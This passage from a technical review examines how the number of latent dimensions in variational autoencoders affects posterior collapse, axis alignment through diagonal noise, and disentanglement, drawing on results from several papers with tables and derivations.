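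### When the number of active latents is wrong

When latents return to the prior, researchers call it "posterior collapse", because the encoder's distribution for a picture is called the posterior. Some use the term when a single latent switches off, and others only when every latent does. Wang and Ziyin think partial collapse may be useful, because it removes noise, but that complete collapse should be avoided. A completely collapsed model outputs the same picture whatever its input.

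The linear threshold carries over to nonlinear networks in some experiments. Wang and Ziyin trained a nonlinear VAE with five latents on MNIST, and its latents switched off at roughly the values of β that the linear theory predicts. All five were off at around β = 5.

Lucas and colleagues had found a less tidy picture in 2019. They trained VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST and let each model learn the decoder's noise variance σ² along with its other weights. They counted a latent as collapsed if its KL cost was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. The models differed only in the value of σ² at the start:

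| σ² at the start | σ² after training | Collapsed latents | Latents left, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.320 | 73.75% | about 53 |
| 1 | 1.183 | 47.88% | about 104 |
| 0.1 | 1.194 | 29.25% | about 142 |
| 0.01 | 1.194 | 23.00% | 154 |
| 0.001 | 1.208 | 27.00% | 146 |

In the linear model, the final σ² determines how many latents survive. The last four rows end with almost the same σ², yet between 104 and 154 latents survive. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, the results were the opposite of what the linear rule predicts. A model with 500 latents that started at σ² = 1 finished at 0.0875 with 55% of its latents collapsed. One that started at 0.001 finished at 0.104, which should mean more pruning, but none of its latents had collapsed. Lucas and colleagues suggest that deep VAEs get stuck in local optima, which learning σ² removes in linear ones.

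These results show that the number of active latents is an unreliable estimate of d, because it depends on a setting unrelated to the data. We can't tell which model came closest to the true number of factors in handwritten digits or faces, because nobody knows that number.

The schedule for β can also change how many latents stay active. KL annealing, a common remedy for collapse, starts training at β = 0 and raises β gradually. Lucas and colleagues found that this kept more latents active at first, but when σ² was fixed, they collapsed as β rose. When the model learned σ², annealing reduced the final amount of collapse.

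Other penalties that make latents inactive can be just as sensitive to the weight they are given. Clapham and colleagues also tested least-volume autoencoders, which have no KL penalty and instead penalise the product of the latents' variances. These models had both active and inactive latents only when the penalty's weight was within a roughly fivefold range. No latents collapsed below that range, and all of them collapsed above it.

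### Forcing every latent to stay active

Some methods work against pruning, and they show what a model may do with spare dimensions that it has to use. The clearest example is one of two methods that Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, introduced to make latents uncorrelated. Both add a penalty to the ordinary VAE objective. DIP-VAE-I applies it to the covariance matrix C of the latents' means over the dataset:

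penalty = γ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ² + δ Σᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²

The first sum penalizes correlation between different latents, and the second pushes the variance of each latent's mean towards 1. γ and δ weight the two sums. DIP-VAE-II uses the same formula, but C is the covariance of the sampled latents, so each diagonal entry also includes the latent's average noise variance.

DIP-VAE-I penalizes an inactive latent and DIP-VAE-II does not. The latent's mean is the same for every input, so under DIP-VAE-I its diagonal entry in the covariance matrix is 0 and it incurs a penalty of δ. DIP-VAE-II also counts the noise, which contributes a variance of 1, so the entry is 1 and the penalty is zero. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend DIP-VAE-II when there are fewer factors than latents, and warn that keeping every latent active may split an attribute across several.

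Two factors can produce ten uncorrelated latents, but only if some of the latents are nonlinear functions of the factors. If the square's position p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the functions cos(πp), cos(2πp), cos(3πp) and so on are all uncorrelated, though each depends only on position. Rescaled to variance 1, they satisfy DIP-VAE-I's penalty. This code is modular but splits position over many latents. If width s is scaled in the same way, the product cos(πp)cos(πs) is also uncorrelated with all of them, and it mixes the two factors. The penalty is zero in both cases, so although it forces the spare latents to carry something, it does not favour clean latents over entangled ones.

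Kumar and colleagues tested both methods on dSprites and scored the codes by SAP. SAP is the difference between the scores of the two latents that best predict a factor, averaged over the factors.

| Method on dSprites | SAP score | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| DIP-VAE-I, γ = 10 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, γ = 5 | 0.22 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, γ = 500 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

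"Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations" attributes DIP-VAE-I's lower score to splitting, since dSprites has far fewer factors than the model has latents. This explanation is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. The two methods score about the same at similar penalty strengths, and DIP-VAE-II had an additional penalty on the latents' third moments. SAP also falls whenever two latents predict the same factor equally well, even if neither encodes anything else, so a low score could result from either splitting or mixing. On CelebA, which has many factors, DIP-VAE-I came close to DIP-VAE-II's best score with about 40% less reconstruction error. That fits the idea that keeping every latent active does less harm when there is enough for them to encode.

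### Factor disintegration

Uncorrelated latents can still depend on each other, as the cosines do, so a stricter method might require full independence. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) built such a method in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* and still found splitting. Their model, RTC-VAE, penalises total correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only when the latents are all independent. It also penalises the latents' noise variance so that the means behave like the samples.

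Cheng and colleagues tuned the second penalty during training to keep the noise variances, summed over all the latents, between 0.01 and 0.04. An ordinary inactive latent stays at the prior, where its noise variance is 1, so the model can't prune a latent this way without pushing the sum far above that range.

On Shapes3D, two almost independent latents of an RTC-VAE both represented the object's hue, and another two represented the floor's. Cheng and colleagues call this factor disintegration, meaning that several independent latents represent one factor, each covering part of its range. They explain the idea with wall hue, but the two wall-hue latents they display come from a DIP-VAE-I model and are clearly dependent, though uncorrelated.

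A model can split a factor into coarse and fine values, store them in separate latents, and still meet a requirement that its latents be independent. If every value of the factor is equally common, knowing the coarse part reveals nothing about the fine part. In one RTC-VAE, the two best latents for object hue each held a part of the hue that the other lacked. They explained only 23% and 17% of its variance on a linear fit, and their correlation was 0.017.

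The same model encoded orientation in a single latent, which explained 97% of the variance in orientation, while the next-best latent explained 0.01%. One difference is that hue is periodic in Shapes3D and orientation is not, so a continuous code needs at least two latents for hue. The sine and cosine of the hue angle would be uncorrelated but dependent, much like DIP-VAE-I's two latents for wall hue. All the split factors that Cheng and colleagues name are hues, so some of what they call disintegration may be a reasonable way to store a periodic factor rather than a misuse of spare dimensions.

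### The same number of latents, different mixtures

Pruning brings a model closer to full disentanglement. Of the 45 conditions counted earlier for a linear code with ten latents and five factors, switching off five latents satisfies 25. The other 20 require that each active latent not depend on four of the five factors, and a model with no spare dimensions has to meet the same 20.

In a linear VAE, pruning the unneeded latents does little to disentangle the ones that remain. Suppose that the model has ten latents, that position and width move the picture in two perpendicular directions, each with variance 4, and that β = σ² = 1. If each factor has its own latent, the KL divergence is ½ log 4 per active latent, or 1.39 nats in total, and the other eight latents are switched off. The two active latents could instead be (p + s)/√2 and (p − s)/√2, where p and s are position and width scaled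 to equal variance. Each would then mix position and width, but they would still have variance 4 and perpendicular directions, so the reconstruction error, the KL divergence and the number of latents switched off would be the same. If the two variances differ, the objective favours the orientation of the principal components, but these need not be the factors.

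## Why do latent axes sometimes line up with the factors anyway?

Variational autoencoders often encode position in one latent and size in another, although a rotated code would reconstruct the pictures equally well. The main cause is that the encoder gives each latent its own noise level but, to save computation, keeps the noise in different latents uncorrelated. Researchers call this a diagonal posterior, because the covariance matrix of the noise has zeros off its diagonal. This noise always lines up with the latent axes, so some rotations of the code give a higher training loss than others.

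The axes that give the lowest loss are roughly the directions in which the pictures vary most. Whether those directions match the factors depends on the data and on how the loss measures differences between pictures.

### Two factors in a linear model

In the linear VAE again, with β = σ² = 1, suppose position and width move the picture in perpendicular directions with variances 9 and 4. The position latent then has a noise variance of 1/9 and the width latent 1/4. With one latent on each axis, the noise around a picture's code forms an ellipse that is narrower along the position axis, where noise distorts the reconstruction more.

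Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both latents mix position and width. The best noise would then be the same ellipse turned by the same angle, but a tilted ellipse requires correlated noise, which the encoder can't produce. The best noise it can produce is a circle with variance 0.154. This is too noisy for position and more precise than necessary for width, and the KL penalty increases with precision, so the loss rises by 0.08 nats per picture.

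Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences*, gives a general formula for what diagonal noise costs. For two active latents whose directions have variances λ₁ and λ₂, rotated by an angle θ, it reduces to

extra cost = (β/2) log[1 + (λ₁ − λ₂)² sin²(2θ) / (4λ₁λ₂)]

| Variances | Extra cost at 10° (nats, β = 1) | Extra cost at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
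| 9 and 4 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 16 and 4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 100 and 4 | 0.26 | 0.96 |

Two factors of unequal variance therefore end up in separate latents, as long as they move the picture in perpendicular directions. With equal variances, the ideal noise is circular and looks the same after any rotation, which is why mixing two equally strong factors carried no penalty in the earlier example. The horizontal and vertical positions in dSprites are close to this case because they have the same range and move the same shapes, so a linear VAE's objective would not favor separating them.

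*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) describes the same result by counting solutions. If the noise can have any covariance, a linear VAE has infinitely many best decoders, one for each rotation. If the noise is diagonal and the variances all differ, the best decoders differ only in the order and signs of their axes. Allen's linear models with diagonal noise also took notably longer to train because their axes rotated into place slowly, which fits the small penalties in the table.

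The formula also covers splitting, where two latents share one direction. An inactive latent corresponds here to a direction with variance 1, so setting λ₁ = 9, λ₂ = 1 and θ = 45° gives a penalty of 0.51 nats, matching the earlier result. Diagonal noise therefore discourages mixing and splitting for the same reason, and spare latents do not weaken this effect in a linear model.

### Decoders that curve

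Real decoders are nonlinear, so the direction in which each latent changes the picture varies from one picture to the next. The decoder's Jacobian J records how fast each pixel changes as each latent changes. Entry (i, j) of JᵀJ is the dot product of the changes made by latents i and j, so it is zero when those changes, as vectors of pixel values, are perpendicular.

Rolínek and colleagues argued in 2018 that diagonal noise pushes the decoder towards this kind of local orthogonality. Their relationship was approximate, and Allen replaces it with an exact one. For a VAE with Gaussian noise, the best noise covariance Σ for a picture satisfies

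Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) E[JᵀJ − e·H]

Here e is the reconstruction error, H contains the decoder's second derivatives, and E averages over the noise. If Σ must be diagonal, the equation can hold in full only when the average on the right is also diagonal. In a linear model H is zero and J is constant, so the latents must act in perpendicular directions.

Allen identifies three gaps in the argument when the model is nonlinear. The equation constrains an average over the noise, so the decoder could violate orthogonality at individual points. It doesn't constrain regions of latent space that the noise never reaches. The two terms inside the average could also both be non-diagonal, with off-diagonal entries that cancel. Allen suggests that these gaps may explain why VAEs disentangle on some runs and not others. They may also explain why a larger β can help, since it widens the noise and so constrains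 the decoder over more of the latent space.

*Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022), as summarised in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the encoder. Diagonal noise makes the encoder's Jacobian orthogonal, and when the noise is small, the decoder nearly inverts the encoder and so has the same property. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) also proves that the best decoder has an approximately diagonal JᵀJ, and treats this as a severe restriction on what the decoder can represent. The proof assumes that different codes always give different pictures. This is false for a model with inactive latents, because changing an inactive latent doesn't change the picture, so the result is best read as applying only to the active latents.

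Local orthogonality narrows the choice of axes but does not fully determine it. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* gives the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by two Cartesian coordinates or by its distance and angle from a centre. Both descriptions have perpendicular directions at nearly every point, yet each is an entangled version of the other. Proofs that orthogonality identifies the factors therefore need a further assumption to rule out one of the two descriptions.

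### Why the β-VAE objective can also be invariant to rotation

In 2019 Mathieu and colleagues proved that the β-VAE objective has the same value for every rotation of the code if the prior is a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction and the encoder's noise is also Gaussian. This seems to contradict all of the above.

The difference is in what they assume about the noise. Their proof replaces the encoder's mean μ with Rμ and its noise covariance S with RSRᵀ, where R is the rotation. This rotates the noise along with the code, which is possible only if the encoder can produce the rotated noise.

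| Noise the encoder can produce | Can the noise turn with the code? | Does rotation change the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Any covariance | Yes | No |
| One variance shared by all latents | Yes, since a sphere has no orientation | No |
| A separate variance for each latent | Only if the turned covariance is still diagonal | Usually |

Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge the case in the last row, noting that when the encoder's covariance is diagonal, a larger β can indirectly favour some representations by strengthening an existing bias. Standard VAEs belong to this case, so the theorem does not show that their axes are arbitrary.

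They also used the noise to answer the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues. That theorem constructs different codes that explain the data equally well, but a VAE's training objective also depends on the noise, so it may score them differently. A tangled code tends to place dissimilar pictures close together, where the noise makes them hard to tell apart. Mathieu and colleagues made an exception to this argument for rotations under the standard prior, but diagonal noise removes most of that exception.

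Their experiments on dSprites are less encouraging. With the standard prior, raising β did not improve disentanglement. Priors with a different spread for each latent scored better at the same reconstruction error, and priors with heavier tails than a bell curve scored better but made reconstructions slightly worse. They trained 100 networks for each estimate and found very large variation between runs. The gain from unequal spreads is a little puzzling, because rescaling each latent turns such a prior back into the standard one without changing the best achievable loss. The gain presumably comes from how training proceeds.

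### What happens when the noise can tilt

If diagonal noise causes the alignment, giving the encoder noise with full covariance should remove it. Allen tested this on dSprites with ten latents, five more than the number of factors, and averaged the results over five runs. Disentanglement and the orthogonality of the decoder both broadly rose with β when the noise was diagonal, but showed no clear trend when it had full covariance. The values of β included 0.001 and 1, so part of the rise may reflect how little alignment there is when the noise is tiny. The rise therefore need not conflict with the flat result of Mathieu and colleagues.

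*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* ran a similar test with a normalising flow, a network that can transform simple noise into almost any distribution. It otherwise kept the architecture, training procedure and objective the same. One of its measures was the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, MIG is the difference between how much information the two most informative latents carry about it, divided by the factor's entropy. These values are averaged over all factors, and the maximum score is 1.

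| Dataset | Score | Diagonal noise | Flexible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | MIG | 0.107 | 0.044 |
| dSprites | Modularity (DCI) | 0.188 | 0.098 |
| Shapes3D | MIG | 0.228 | 0.062 |
| Shapes3D | Modularity (DCI) | 0.535 | 0.184 |

All the scores fell by about half or more, averaged over ten seeds. If independent latents were enough for disentanglement, the more flexible model should have scored higher, because it should match the prior better. The paper also notes that normalising flows trained as standalone generative models generally don't disentangle, even though they face the same pressure towards independent latents as a VAE.

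The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the noise tilt, because a flow can also make the noise curved or lopsided. The evidence that diagonal noise contributes to alignment is still fairly strong, but diagonal noise doesn't guarantee a good result, since even the diagonal models scored poorly on dSprites.

### Is the match with the factors luck in the data?

The mechanism tends to align latents with principal directions, which can differ from the factors even in a linear model. Suppose that position and width have equal effects on the picture, with variance 4 each, but in directions 60 degrees apart instead of perpendicular, and that background noise adds variance 1 in every direction. The principal directions are then the sum and the difference of the two factors, with variances 7 and 3. A linear VAE will align its latents with these directions, because keeping position and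 width in separate latents raises the loss by 0.09 nats. So the same training pressure that separated the factors in the earlier example reliably mixes them here.

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, suspected that this problem happens not to arise in the standard datasets. They first proved that a simplified linear VAE learns exactly the axes of principal component analysis, a stronger result than orthogonality alone. They argued that in nonlinear models the axes depend on how pictures vary among near neighbours, so a small change to every picture might be enough to rotate the axes.

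To design such a change, they trained β-VAEs from many random starts and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled, as measured by MIG. They froze both encoders, then trained a third network to add a faint pattern to each picture that would make it easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder from the disentangled one. The pattern depended only on the picture's factors and didn't change them. They capped its size at 0.1 per pixel on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D.

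They then trained new models on the original pictures, on the changed ones, and on pictures with random pixel noise of the same maximum size. Every model had as many latents as there were factors, because pruning too many or too few latents could have hidden a change in alignment. These are the mean MIG scores over ten seeds:

| Method | dSprites: original | Changed | Random noise | Shapes3D: original | Changed | Random noise |
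|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

(FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty on dependence between latents. SlowVAE and PCL learn from sequences in which the factors change over time, and PCL is the only method here that is not a VAE.)

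On Shapes3D, the designed pattern lowered the β-VAE's score almost to 0.06, the score of an ordinary autoencoder, whose axes have no preferred direction. Random noise did not lower the score. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because random noise alone cut the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14 and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the small differences between dSprites pictures, which let noise hide minor factors such as orientation.

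PCL kept its scores, so the changed pictures still contained enough information to separate the factors. SlowVAE also had information about time, but its scores still dropped, which suggests that its success had depended on the same chance property of the data as that of the other VAEs. Stronger regularisation restored some of the lost performance, but the recovery began only when the models were pruning latents they needed.

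The entangled models in this study mixed factors in a structured way. On Shapes3D, they repeatedly used two latents as a plane, with the wall's hue as the angle and the object's orientation as the distance from the centre. This may be partly because hue is periodic and needs two latents, so a model with exactly as many latents as factors has to combine hue with another factor. More latents might have removed this particular problem, but the experiment did not test that.

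Zietlow and colleagues designed the pattern to make β-VAEs fail, so the score drops show that alignment on these datasets is fragile. The drops don't measure how often the principal directions of natural pictures line up with the factors, and Zietlow and colleagues leave that question open.

The match also depends on how the loss compares pictures. A squared-error loss compares them pixel by pixel, and pixel differences need not follow the factors. If a white square is 8 pixels wide, moving it by 1 pixel changes 16 pixels and moving it by 4 changes 64. Any move of 8 or more changes 128, because the old and new squares no longer overlap. If the square can only move in steps of 8, all its positions are therefore equally far apart in pixel terms, regardless of distance or direction, and the loss contains no information about the horizontal and vertical axes that a person sees.

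### Aligned axes that still mix factors

A code may line up with the latent axes without separating the factors. Kalinin studied this for data that fall into classes, such as types of structure in microscope images. Kalinin represented each class by one typical picture and assumed an ideal decoder, so the main results come from formulas and numerical optimisation rather than trained networks.

In this model each class occupies its own region of latent space, with a transition zone, or wall, between neighbours. Noise with a diagonal covariance favours walls that cross a latent axis at right angles and penalises tilted ones. The penalty grows with R, the squared difference between two classes' pictures divided by 8βσ². With two latents, the penalty for a wall at 45 degrees is 0.001 nats when the classes are barely distinguishable and 0.281 nats when R = 10, and it levels off at ½ log 2, or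 0.347 nats, as R grows. With m latents, the limit for a wall that cuts diagonally across all of them is ½ log m, so extra dimensions strengthen the preference for aligned walls.

But nothing in this preference ties an axis to a particular physical factor. Kalinin compared several ways of encoding three equally common classes that all vary along the same continuous factor:

- **Disentangled, two latents:** the class is on one latent and the factor on the other.
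- **Disentangled, three latents:** the classes form a triangle in two latents and the factor has the third.
- **Folded:** everything is on one latent. The factor runs up through its range for the first class, back down for the second and up again for the third.

The folded layouts use fewer nats than both disentangled ones. A latent that encodes the factor already has low noise, so storing the class there as well adds roughly the information in the label, log 3, or 1.10 nats. With a separate latent, the noise in that latent must also be reduced, which takes more nats. In the simpler case of two classes with R = 10, Kalinin's formulas give about 1.2 nats for a separate latent, compared with log 2, or 0.69, for folding.

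The folded code is much like the packed code (6i + j, 0) from the first section. Its only active latent has no second direction to be misaligned with, but it carries both factors. Spare dimensions would not help here, because the model does better by leaving them empty. The pressure that prunes surplus latents can also prune ones that a disentangled code would need.

For two continuous factors, the comparison is much closer. With βσ² = 1, Kalinin's approximate formulas imply that adding a factor of variance 16 raises the loss by about 1.89 nats whether the model gives the factor its own latent or folds it into another factor's latent as four parallel strands. Smaller corrections would determine which option has the lower loss.

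Training also may not find the folded codes. Kalinin trained VAEs with two latents on synthetic data with three independent factors, where a fold could have preserved all three. The networks usually dropped the third factor or mixed it weakly with the others, and did not produce the ordered strands that the theory predicts.

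## What happens in experiments that change the number of latent dimensions?

A direct test would train the same model on the same images with increasing numbers of latents and score how well each version separates the factors. Few researchers have run that test. In the closest experiments, extra latents sometimes carry no information and do no harm, and sometimes encode information that should be in other latents. Which happens seems to depend more on the training objective than on the number of latents.

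### The first β-VAE scores

In 2017 Higgins and colleagues tested the β-VAE on dSprites. Each of the VAEs they scored had ten latents for the five factors.

To score a model, they picked one factor, such as size, and drew pairs of images with the same size but other factors chosen at random. They recorded how much the two codes in a pair differed on each latent and averaged these differences over many pairs. A linear classifier then predicted from the averages which factor the pairs shared. If one latent encodes only size, the average difference on that latent is close to zero whenever size is the shared factor, so the task is easy. They left shape out of the test, so there were four possible answers and guessing would score 25%.

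| Code | Score |
|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23% |
| First ten principal components | 84.9% |
| Plain VAE, β = 1 | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |

The plain VAE and the β-VAE had the same architecture and number of latents, so spare latents can't account for the gap between 62% and 99%. In the plain VAE, every latent but one encoded at least two factors. The β-VAE encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size in one latent each, and rotation in two, apparently as a sine and a cosine. Its uninformative latents stayed close to the prior.

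The β-VAE was not fully disentangled, despite its score of 99%, because shape had no latent of its own. This does not lower the score because the classifier used to compute it never has to identify shape. When Higgins and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier to identify shape from the β-VAE's code, it was right for 50% of the images, compared with 33% for guessing.

The 99% also describes only the better runs. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores because a few runs had diverged. The high score for principal components is another reason for caution. The classifier can combine evidence from all ten latents, so a code can score well without giving each factor its own latent.

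### Does a larger latent layer need a larger β?

Higgins and colleagues also varied the number of latents, up to 200, while keeping the rest of the architecture fixed. For each number, an intermediate β gave the best disentanglement. When β was too low, the latents had enough capacity to mix the factors, and when it was too high, they could not represent all the factors separately. Higgins and colleagues concluded that larger latent layers need a higher β.

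If so, spare dimensions would make disentanglement harder in a specific way, by requiring more pressure. But the β in their plot is not the β in the training objective. They plotted

β_norm = βm/n

where m is the number of latents and n is the number of pixels, here 4,096. Their appendix derives this by dividing the whole objective by n and writing the total KL penalty as m times the average penalty per latent. Neither step affects which model is best, only the number attached to each run. With β = 4 at every size, the normalised value still rises steeply:

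| Latents | β in the objective | Normalised β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.098 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.195 |

According to the figure's caption, the best normalised β correlates positively with the number of latents. This correlation would appear even if the best raw β were the same at every size. If the best raw β fell from 4 to 2 between 10 and 200 latents, the normalised value would still rise tenfold. To support the conclusion, the best normalised β would have to rise more than twentyfold over that range, and neither the text nor the appendix lists the raw values needed to check this.

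Inactive latents add nothing to the KL penalty, whereas the normalisation would make sense if every latent carried a similar share of the information. If the total KL is 20 nats, the average is 2 nats per latent with ten latents and 0.1 nats with 200, and the twentyfold rise in normalised β cancels the fall in the average. In the linear VAE, the threshold for keeping a latent active does not depend on how many other latents there are, so that model gives no reason to expect a larger β either.

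Nonlinear models could behave differently, so Higgins and colleagues may still be right. The question has had little attention since. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) again used ten latents in every model and lists the interaction between latent size and penalty strength as a topic for future research.

### Spare latents that copy another block

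*Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* (Lopez, Huetter and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence of harm. It studies models that compare two datasets, with biological uses in mind, such as comparing untreated cells with cells that have an altered gene. The model is a VAE with two blocks of latents. The background block describes variation that both datasets share. The salient block describes what the treatment adds, and the model sets it to zero for untreated cells.

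They first proved that the two blocks cannot mix if the model has the right number of latents in each. The proof assumes that the true generating function and the decoder are both one-to-one, continuous, and made of linear pieces, as ReLU networks are. They then simulated data with five background and five salient variables, and gave the model either the correct 5 salient latents or too many (7, 10 or 15).

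Their score comes from linear regressions that predict each true block from each learned block. It is the average correlation for matching blocks minus the average for mismatched ones. (The printed formula has a sign error, but the tables match this version.) All figures are averages over five runs:

| Salient latents (true number: 5) | Background variables recovered from background block | Salient variables recovered from salient block | Background variables leaking into salient block | Separation score |
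|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

As the salient block grew, the model lost no information and the background block stayed as clean as before. The salient block, which had the spare latents, was the only one to get worse. It took on copies of the background variables. A regression can fit better by chance with fifteen latents than with five, but with 1,500 samples per dataset, fifteen random latents would reach a correlation of only about 0.1.

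These models had the usual KL penalty, which penalizes redundant copies in a linear VAE but evidently did not prevent them here. Lopez and colleagues also tried a method that reweights the two datasets at each step so that improving on one does not worsen results on the other. With that method, the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.70. The data and architecture were the same, so at least part of the leak came from how training proceeded.

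The score measures how well two blocks are separated, not how well single factors are. A linear regression undoes any linear mixing within a block, so a score of 0.83 is possible even if five salient latents each mix all five salient variables. The score also doesn't show whether the leak was confined to the spare latents. If it was, five of the fifteen latents would still describe the salient variables cleanly, and the code would pass the lenient test, which requires only a subset of the latents to do so.

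### Why linear models do not leak

Lopez and colleagues proved that this leak cannot happen in a linear model that fits both datasets, however many spare latents it has. Suppose the true measurements are x = Uz + Vs, where the vector z holds the background variables and s holds the salient ones, all independent standard Gaussians. The model has the same form, but with longer vectors z̃ and s̃ and wider matrices Ũ and Ṽ.

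1. In untreated cells s is zero, so the covariance of the measurements is UUᵀ. A model that fits these cells must have ŨŨᵀ = UUᵀ.
2. In treated cells the covariance is UUᵀ + VVᵀ. Subtracting the first equation leaves ṼṼᵀ = VVᵀ.
3. It follows that Ũ = UO₁ and Ṽ = VO₂, where the rows of O₁ and of O₂ are perpendicular unit vectors.
4. The two descriptions therefore match when z = O₁z̃ and s = O₂s̃, so each true block depends only on its own learned block.

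The proof works because variances add. Because the salient block is off in the untreated cells, the background block has to produce all the background variation there. This leaves no background variation for the salient block to explain in the treated cells. But O₁ can include any rotation, so the result does not separate the factors within a block.

A nonlinear decoder can avoid this by using one latent as a switch. In the counterexample that Lopez and colleagues give, the data are the pair (z, s). The model has one background latent, z̃, and two salient latents, s̃ and a spare one, v. The decoder's first output is z̃ when s̃ is at least zero and v when s̃ is negative, and its second output is s̃. Since z̃ and v are both standard Gaussians, the output has the right distribution. In untreated cells, s̃ and v are zero, so the output is (z̃, 0), which is also right. But in half of the treated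 cells, the background variable z is represented by v, which is in the salient block.

This decoder jumps at s̃ = 0, but a smooth one can have a similar effect. If its first output is z̃ cos s̃ + v sin s̃, that output is still a standard Gaussian for every value of s̃, because the squares of the two weights add up to one. A ReLU network could only approximate either decoder. The counterexample therefore shows how a leak can be consistent with the data, but the networks in the experiment may have leaked in some other way.

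A penalty on dependence between the two blocks repaired much of the damage. With ten salient latents, these were the scores:

| Weight of the penalty | Separation score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.32 |
| Adjusted during training | 0.77 |

In the last row, the penalty weight rises or falls during training to keep the dependence below a fixed limit. This cut the leak from 0.45 to 0.23, but the score was still below the 0.83 of a model with the right number of latents. Too strong a penalty destroys information, and at a weight of 100, recovery of the background variables had already fallen from 0.91 to 0.80.

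Lopez and colleagues also applied their models to measurements from 33,820 leukaemia cells, with ten latents in each block. Nobody knows the true numbers for these cells, so they could only measure how well one block predicted the other, expressed as a correlation. The adjustable penalty lowered it from 0.40 to 0.28.

### Thousands of models with ten latents

The best-known large experiment on disentanglement kept the number of latents fixed at ten. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE at six regularisation strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each setting, for a total of 12,600 models.

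The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

This matters most to someone whose data have no labels, because computing the scores requires the true factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for a substitute among quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the KL penalty, and found no clear pattern. They also tried borrowing settings. They chose the setting that did best on one score and one dataset, trained with a new seed, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model:

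| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing a setting at random would give about 50%. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, added an eighth dataset, bringing the total to over 14,000 models. The best figure became 81.9% and the worst 52.7%. Without labels for the data at hand, choosing a setting this way is only slightly better than choosing at random.

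The study shows that common methods with a few spare latents do not disentangle reliably. It can't show that the spare latents are the cause, because all its models have them. The number of spare latents differs between datasets, but so do the images. The β-VAEs that Zietlow and colleagues trained had exactly as many latents as factors, and their average MIG on dSprites was still only 0.23.

As regularisation grew stronger in the experiments by Locatello and colleagues, the sampled latents became less correlated, as the methods intend, but in most methods the means became more correlated. Spare latents may well be involved. Strong regularisation switches latents off, and Clapham and colleagues later found that the means of inactive latents still hold faint information about the picture, which probably duplicates what the active latents encode. The measure that Locatello and colleagues used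 ignores the scale of each latent, so these faint traces count in full when it is applied to the means. In the samples, noise masks them.

Variation between seeds also limits what a small sweep can detect. If a researcher compares two latent sizes with five runs at each size, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 times the standard deviation between seeds, so only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more will stand out. With 50 runs at each size, the limit falls to 0.4 standard deviations.

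In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) trained 1,080 β-VAEs with 10, 25 or 50 latents on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube, which have seven factors. Half of the models learned from single images, and none fully separated the factors. The other half learned from pairs of images that differed in only one factor, and 29% of these models scored above 99% on DCI disentanglement, which is high when each latent helps to predict only one factor.

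Dittadi and colleagues pooled the three sizes in these figures, so we can't compare 10 latents with 50. But even the smallest models had three more latents than factors, or one more if the cube's hue and rotation each take two because they are periodic. A nearly perfect modular code is therefore possible with spare latents when the training data contain the right information.

### Newer sweeps, including some where more latents helped

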